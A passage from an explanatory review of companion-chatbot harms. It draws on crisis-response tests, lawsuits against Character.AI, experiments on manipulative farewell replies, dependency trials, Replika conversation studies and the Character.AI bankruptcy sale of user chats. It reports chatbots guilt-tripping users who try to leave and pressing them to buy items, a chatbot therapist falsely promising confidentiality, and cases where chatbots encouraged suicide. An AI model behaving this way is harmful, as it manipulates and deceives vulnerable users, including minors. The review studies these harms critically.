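Users cannot count on a chatbot to respond well in a crisis. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a later review, cites a study by Pichowicz and colleagues in which none of 29 commercially available chatbot agents gave an adequate response to a crisis. The review attributes the difference between helpful and inadequate chatbots to whether their makers designed them for clinical use, rather than to the underlying technology. Most companion apps were not designed for clinical use, since their makers sell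 company and entertainment. An inadequate response in a test is not evidence that a chatbot has caused a death, and a student may feel that a chatbot helped even if a clinician would have judged its answer inadequate.

### Bad advice or misplaced trust?

Weidinger and colleagues foresaw that a chatbot might endorse suicide, but they classified this under misinformation (area III), not area V. Under that classification, the danger is that the user will follow bad advice. Their example was a test in which a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-3 told a fictitious patient that they should kill themselves.

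The fasting advice in Kentucky's complaint fits that description, but Setzer's last conversation doesn't, because the chatbot made no false claim about health. Within the story, it was replying affectionately. If the conversation contributed to his death, it did so because of what the character had come to mean to him, which falls under area V. The Belgian case falls under both areas. Eliza's replies were false and dangerous, and Pierre had also made it his confidant, so he had reason to take them more seriously than the same words from a search engine.

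The overlap matters for prevention. A filter for harmful statements might have caught Eliza's last questions. Pierre might also have seen Chai's new message, since he had stated his suicidal thoughts openly. But "come home" might not have triggered either measure. To recognise the danger, a system would have had to connect the phrase with Setzer's earlier messages. Otherwise, the company would have had to keep a 14-year-old out of such a relationship.

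Area V does not discuss children separately, and this now looks like its most serious omission. Both American complaints depend heavily on age. Garcia argued that her son was too immature to understand that the Daenerys character was not real, and the Kentucky Attorney General argues that Character.AI exploits children's inability to tell real friends from artificial ones. Neither claim has been proved, and many 14-year-olds surely know that a chatbot is software. But a theory about people trusting chatbots too much ought to consider children, because they have the least experience in judging whom to trust.

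In November 2025 Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to users under 18. Kentucky says that children can get around this by entering a false birth date. According to Nolan, lawyers for the families worried that suddenly cutting off young users who had become dependent on the chatbots might harm them. The Replika update is a good reason to take that worry seriously.

### Who gets the blame?

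Weidinger and colleagues also warned of an "accountability shift", in which people who see a chatbot as human-like blame it for the harm and overlook its developers. The Belgian coverage shows a trace of this. La Libre wrote that Eliza had done nothing to prevent Pierre's death, treating the chatbot like a negligent friend. But even there, the shift did not last long. Belga News Agency reported that Mathieu Michel, Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, responded that publishers could not use technology to avoid their own responsibilities.

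Garcia and Kentucky both sued the company and its founders personally, and Garcia also sued Google. None of the defendants' main arguments was that the chatbot itself was to blame. Conway observed in a footnote to her order that a chatbot is not a "person" and has no rights under the Bill of Rights.

The free-speech defence could have had a similar effect to the one Weidinger and colleagues feared. If Conway had accepted that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, Garcia might have been unable to hold anyone liable for them. But this gap in accountability would not have required anyone to mistake the chatbot for a person.

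The app's human-like design helped Garcia's case because she presented it as a product defect. Research on the risks also helped. She cited warnings by Google employees that users might read too much meaning into a language model's output, and the District Court held that her allegations, if true, could support an inference that Google knew the app was defective. Kentucky similarly cites a 2022 paper on LaMDA, the Google chatbot the founders had worked on, and alleges that they knew their model could "exploit user trust". Published warnings about a technology can therefore make it harder for its developers to say later that they did not foresee the harm.

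The companies' finances may be a bigger obstacle to accountability than confusion about who is responsible. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported Character.AI's bankruptcy less than a week after Kentucky filed its unredacted complaint. The bankruptcy could leave less money for anyone who wins a case against the company.

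## Do companion apps exploit users' trust or reinforce stereotypes?

Few users of companion apps suffer the kind of harm alleged in the lawsuits, but the remaining risks in area V could affect any user. Weidinger and colleagues anticipated that companies could exploit people's trust in a conversational agent to influence them or obtain their private information. They also said that gender and ethnic stereotyping had already been observed.

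### When a user says goodbye

Goodbyes are a good place to look for manipulation because the user has just said they want to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. De Freitas also led the main study of Replika's ERP update.

The team tested Replika, Character.AI, Chai, the similar apps PolyBuzz and Talkie, and the wellness companion Flourish. The abstract describes "1,200 real farewells", but GPT-4o wrote the user's side of the conversations. GPT-4o said goodbye after four exchanges, and two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was manipulative, with 200 replies per app. They counted 59 percent of replies as manipulative for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.AI, 13.5 for Chai and none for Flourish. The paper's average of 37 percent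 leaves out Flourish, and the average for Replika, Character.AI and Chai alone is about 24 percent.

To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues built a companion chatbot on GPT-4 and had 1,161 American adults chat with it for 15 minutes. Each participant then said goodbye, received one of six replies at random, and could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Type of reply | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Example from the experiment | Average messages sent afterwards |
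|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | "Goodbye and take care" | 0.23 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 |
| Restrains the user | 13% | "No, you're not going" | 1.59 |
| Presses for an answer | 20% | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 |
| Claims to be hurt or needy | 21% | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 |

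A sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, made up 3 percent of the manipulative replies in the apps and was not part of the experiment.

The paper's headline figure, a rise in engagement of "up to 14x", comes from the top two rows. The ratio is large partly because hardly anyone wrote anything after a neutral goodbye. In absolute terms, the most effective reply added three or four messages and about 80 seconds.

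The hint kept people talking by making them curious, while the other replies made some people angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant kept writing after a manipulative reply. Participants repeated that they were leaving in 75 percent of these conversations and were polite about it in 43 percent. Some of the extra engagement therefore came from people trying to leave without being rude to a chatbot, the kind of social response to software that Weidinger and colleagues had described.

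Manipulation of this sort needs very little trust. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. A company also seems to risk little by using the hint. When 1,137 people read a goodbye exchange from a fictional app, the restraining and needy replies made them much more inclined to stop using the app, but the hint did not.

It is less clear that the companies designed their chatbots to do this. The two most common tactics in the apps were the two least effective in the experiment, which would be surprising if developers had tuned the replies to keep people chatting. A character in a romantic story might protest at a goodbye simply because the story calls for it. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from training, from developers' instructions or from neither. But Flourish shows that a companion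 app can let users leave without these tactics, and the other companies could presumably have found the problem with the same simple test.

### Does longer use lower well-being?

Chatting for an extra 80 seconds does not necessarily hurt anyone, and the goodbye experiments did not measure well-being. Weidinger and colleagues' larger worry was that an agent tuned for engagement would lead people to use it too much and leave them worse off.

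The most direct test of this is a randomized trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They used a "steering vector", a pattern added to a language model's internal activity, to adjust how strongly Meta's Llama 3.1 sought a relationship with the user. The versions ranged from cold and formal to a warm one that joked and claimed to have feelings. They assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions, which the participants talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

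People found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones by 11 points out of 100 in the first session, but by only 4 points in the twentieth. Yet over the month the relationship-seeking versions made people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and increased their intention to seek AI companionship in future by a similar amount. Both effects were strongest for moderately relationship-seeking versions, as the most intense ones put people off.

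Human-like warmth created some attachment, which grew while the chatbot's appeal faded. But the relationship-seeking versions had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues calculate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more would come to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They call this pattern a signal of dependency, though it describes two trends over a month and is not a diagnosis.

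The trial also suggests how a company could unintentionally create an engagement-seeking chatbot. Developers often train models on people's ratings of short conversations, where the warm versions look best.

These participants were members of the general public using a research model. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead surveyed 1,182 adult Character.AI users and, about a year later, surveyed 439 of them again. Those using chatbots more intensively at the second survey had slightly lower well-being, even after adjustment for their well-being at the first. Spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of this association.

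The indirect effects were tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations, and the timing of the questions makes the cause hard to establish. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, along with current chatbot use and well-being. Some users may have seen less of their friends because of the app, but others may have turned to it after losing touch with friends. Use at the first survey did not directly predict well-being a year later. The 63 percent dropout rate also weakens the evidence, although the researchers tried to correct for it statistically.

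Other studies have found benefits, mostly immediate ones. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by De Freitas and three colleagues, reports a week-long experiment in which people's loneliness ratings averaged about 7.6 points lower after a chat than before it. But relief after each chat may not make people less lonely over time. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 new university students texted another student, chatted with a supportive chatbot or wrote a sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot improved students' mood but reduced loneliness no more than the journal did.

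De Freitas objects that the students who texted each other had briefly met in person, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. He also cites a six-week study in which a wellness companion improved students' well-being. The trial's senior researcher, Elizabeth Dunn, says that students have many chances to meet people and that a companion might help isolated people more, such as some who are elderly.

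In Guingrich and Graziano's Replika trial, the people chatting with Replika reported a stronger desire for company, support or someone to talk to than the people playing word games, both after one week and after two. The difference had gone by the end of the third week. This result is harder to interpret, because Replika may have made its users more sociable for a while or reminded them of something it couldn't provide.

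The controlled studies therefore support Weidinger and colleagues on attachment but not, so far, on lower well-being. They lasted a few weeks and provide little evidence about people who chat for hours a day. An experimenter can't ethically assign anyone to do that, so surveys like the Character.AI one may remain the main source.

### What users confide

*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) draws on the largest collection of companion conversations, 35,390 excerpts that 10,149 Replika users posted on Reddit, mostly as screenshots, between 2017 and March 2023. Two researchers coded 2,000 of the excerpts for harmful behaviour by the chatbot, and GPT-4o classified the rest.

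In all, 29 percent of the excerpts were classed as harmful. In the researchers' own random sample the figure was 23 percent, so GPT-4o probably flagged too many. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary conversations, since people post the exchanges that delight or appal them. The harmful excerpts broke down as follows:

| Harmful behaviour | Share of harmful excerpts |
|---|---|
| Harassment and violence, including unwanted sexual advances | 34.3% |
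| Breaches of relationship norms, such as disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity | 25.9% |
| False or misleading information | 18.7% |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% |
| Encouraging substance abuse or self-harm | 7.4% |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% |

Manipulation, at 3.5 percent, included attempts to make users feel guilty and get them to buy things. In one exchange, a user didn't have enough in-app currency for a necklace, but Replika asked for it anyway and the user promised to try. The sum was presumably small, but the exchange is very close to what Weidinger and colleagues meant by exploiting trust.

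The "privacy violations" match Weidinger et al.'s prediction less closely. Users reported that Replika seemed to know their nicknames, clothes or routines without being told, and in one excerpt it claimed to have used a hidden camera in somebody's house. Language models readily make such things up, so the excerpts are not good evidence that Luka was watching users, though they are good evidence that some users felt watched.

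Weidinger and colleagues were more concerned with what people would reveal voluntarily. In the British trial, people's comfort with sharing personal information averaged 68 out of 100 across all versions of the model. The relationship-seeking versions raised it by only 2.5 points, while assigning people to talk about emotional topics raised it by almost 7. Most of people's willingness to confide therefore did not depend on the chatbot's warmth. This is compatible with the taxonomy, which includes the possibility that people might also confide in a chatbot because they know it isn't human.

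A company can collect users' confidences without designing its chatbot to extract them. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) reports that Character.AI keeps a record of all its users' conversations, some of which go on for months. A company can build such an archive just by offering a chatbot that remembers people. Extraction would mean instructing or training the chatbot to draw out information the company wants.

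Zhang, Li and colleagues note that companions such as Replika often start conversations and ask probing questions to become more personalised. This is some evidence that the questioning is designed into the apps, but friends also ask how your day went, and a companion that never asked would be a poor one. Internal documents, unlike screenshots, could show whether a company chose the questions for the user's benefit or for the value of the answers.

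### The sale of Character.AI's conversations

Character.AI's bankruptcy tested what happens to the private things users have told a chatbot when the company storing them runs out of money. The company filed for Chapter 11 protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026, and the court approved sale procedures on 4 November, according to the Character.AI Team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

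Two days after the bankruptcy filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia submitted a notice to the court. The opinion piece *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes the notice's account of a test by two consumer groups, in which a Character.AI chatbot posed as a therapist and told the testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise."

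The states set nine conditions for the handling of user data, and the company's draft sale contract omitted all of them, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. In mid-November the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as an opening bidder for the app. The firm was only a day old when Character.AI picked it, according to Constantin (2026) in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*. The firm's $10 million offer put no privacy limits on the buyer, as Hong (2026) noted in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. On 18 November the US Trustee, the official who oversees bankruptcy cases, appointed Lucy Thomson as consumer privacy ombudsman.

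By 24 November, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale of Character.AI chat data. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) relays their count of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of which belonged to minors. They said the data linked each chat to a user's profile and included risk scores for users the company had flagged. They also quoted a Character.AI privacy policy that told users the company did not sell their personal information. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (2026) quotes Maryland's attorney general, Anthony Brown, as saying, "Children trusted these chatbots with their innermost thoughts and deepest fears."

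Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December. Character.AI valued the bid at over $32 million in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), and The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of it was cash. Disney separately bid $20 million for some other assets, including a licence to use some of Character.AI's intellectual property.

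Character.AI denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said that the chats would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters and histories, and that Smirks and Pangs would not receive under-18s' accounts or associated data. As of 5 December, the court had not approved either deal, and a hearing was scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

The company has a point about continuity. After the Replika episode, it is hard to argue that deleting everyone's companions would be the kind option. Excluding minors' accounts also largely meets the states' most serious objection, but only if Character.AI knows which users are minors, and Kentucky alleges in its complaint that children get around the age limit with false birth dates. The buyer will still get adults' conversations if the court approves the sale.

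The sale also includes Character.AI's models, which are trained on users' conversations, according to the company's documentation. Jones argues that deleting a child's chats would not remove whatever a model had learned from them. He points to a 2022 case in which WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy models built with data from children under 13. The states have asked the court to exclude certain sensitive data, and models trained on it, from the sale.

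Weidinger and colleagues feared that whoever held such information might use it for surveillance or to make products more addictive. Nobody has shown that the buyer plans to do either. But the sale shows that what users confide has become a business asset, and users can't know who will hold it in a few years.

The chatbot therapist's promise was false even before the bankruptcy, because the company already stored the chats and used them for training. The promise could have appeared without anyone at Character.AI writing it, since a language model playing a therapist tends to produce the kinds of things therapists say. A user who believed it might still reveal more, which makes it harder to tell whether the company is collecting confidences or extracting them. A company that knows its chatbots make such promises has less excuse for letting them continue.

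### Female and submissive companions

The evidence on stereotyping is much weaker because none of the companion app studies described above was designed to test it. Zhang, Li and colleagues classed 3 percent of their harmful excerpts as biased opinions, such as Replika equating being gay with being "perverted". The taxonomy covers hateful statements like these in area I. The stereotyping risk in area V concerns the chatbot's character, for example an assistant whose female voice and eagerness to please suggest that serving others is women's work.

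Zhang, Li and colleagues cite earlier research finding that many social robots and chatbots have stereotypically feminine traits and come across as cute, sexy or submissive. The needy goodbye "I exist solely for you" would suit such a character, but De Freitas and colleagues did not compare male and female companions. Replika also insulted some users and tried to control others, which is the opposite of submissive.

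Users of companion apps have much more say over the character than users of voice assistants did in 2021, and they often create it themselves. A submissive girlfriend character may therefore reflect what users want as well as what a company has chosen, although companies still decide which characters to promote. To show harm, researchers would also need to test whether months with a compliant companion change how someone treats other people.
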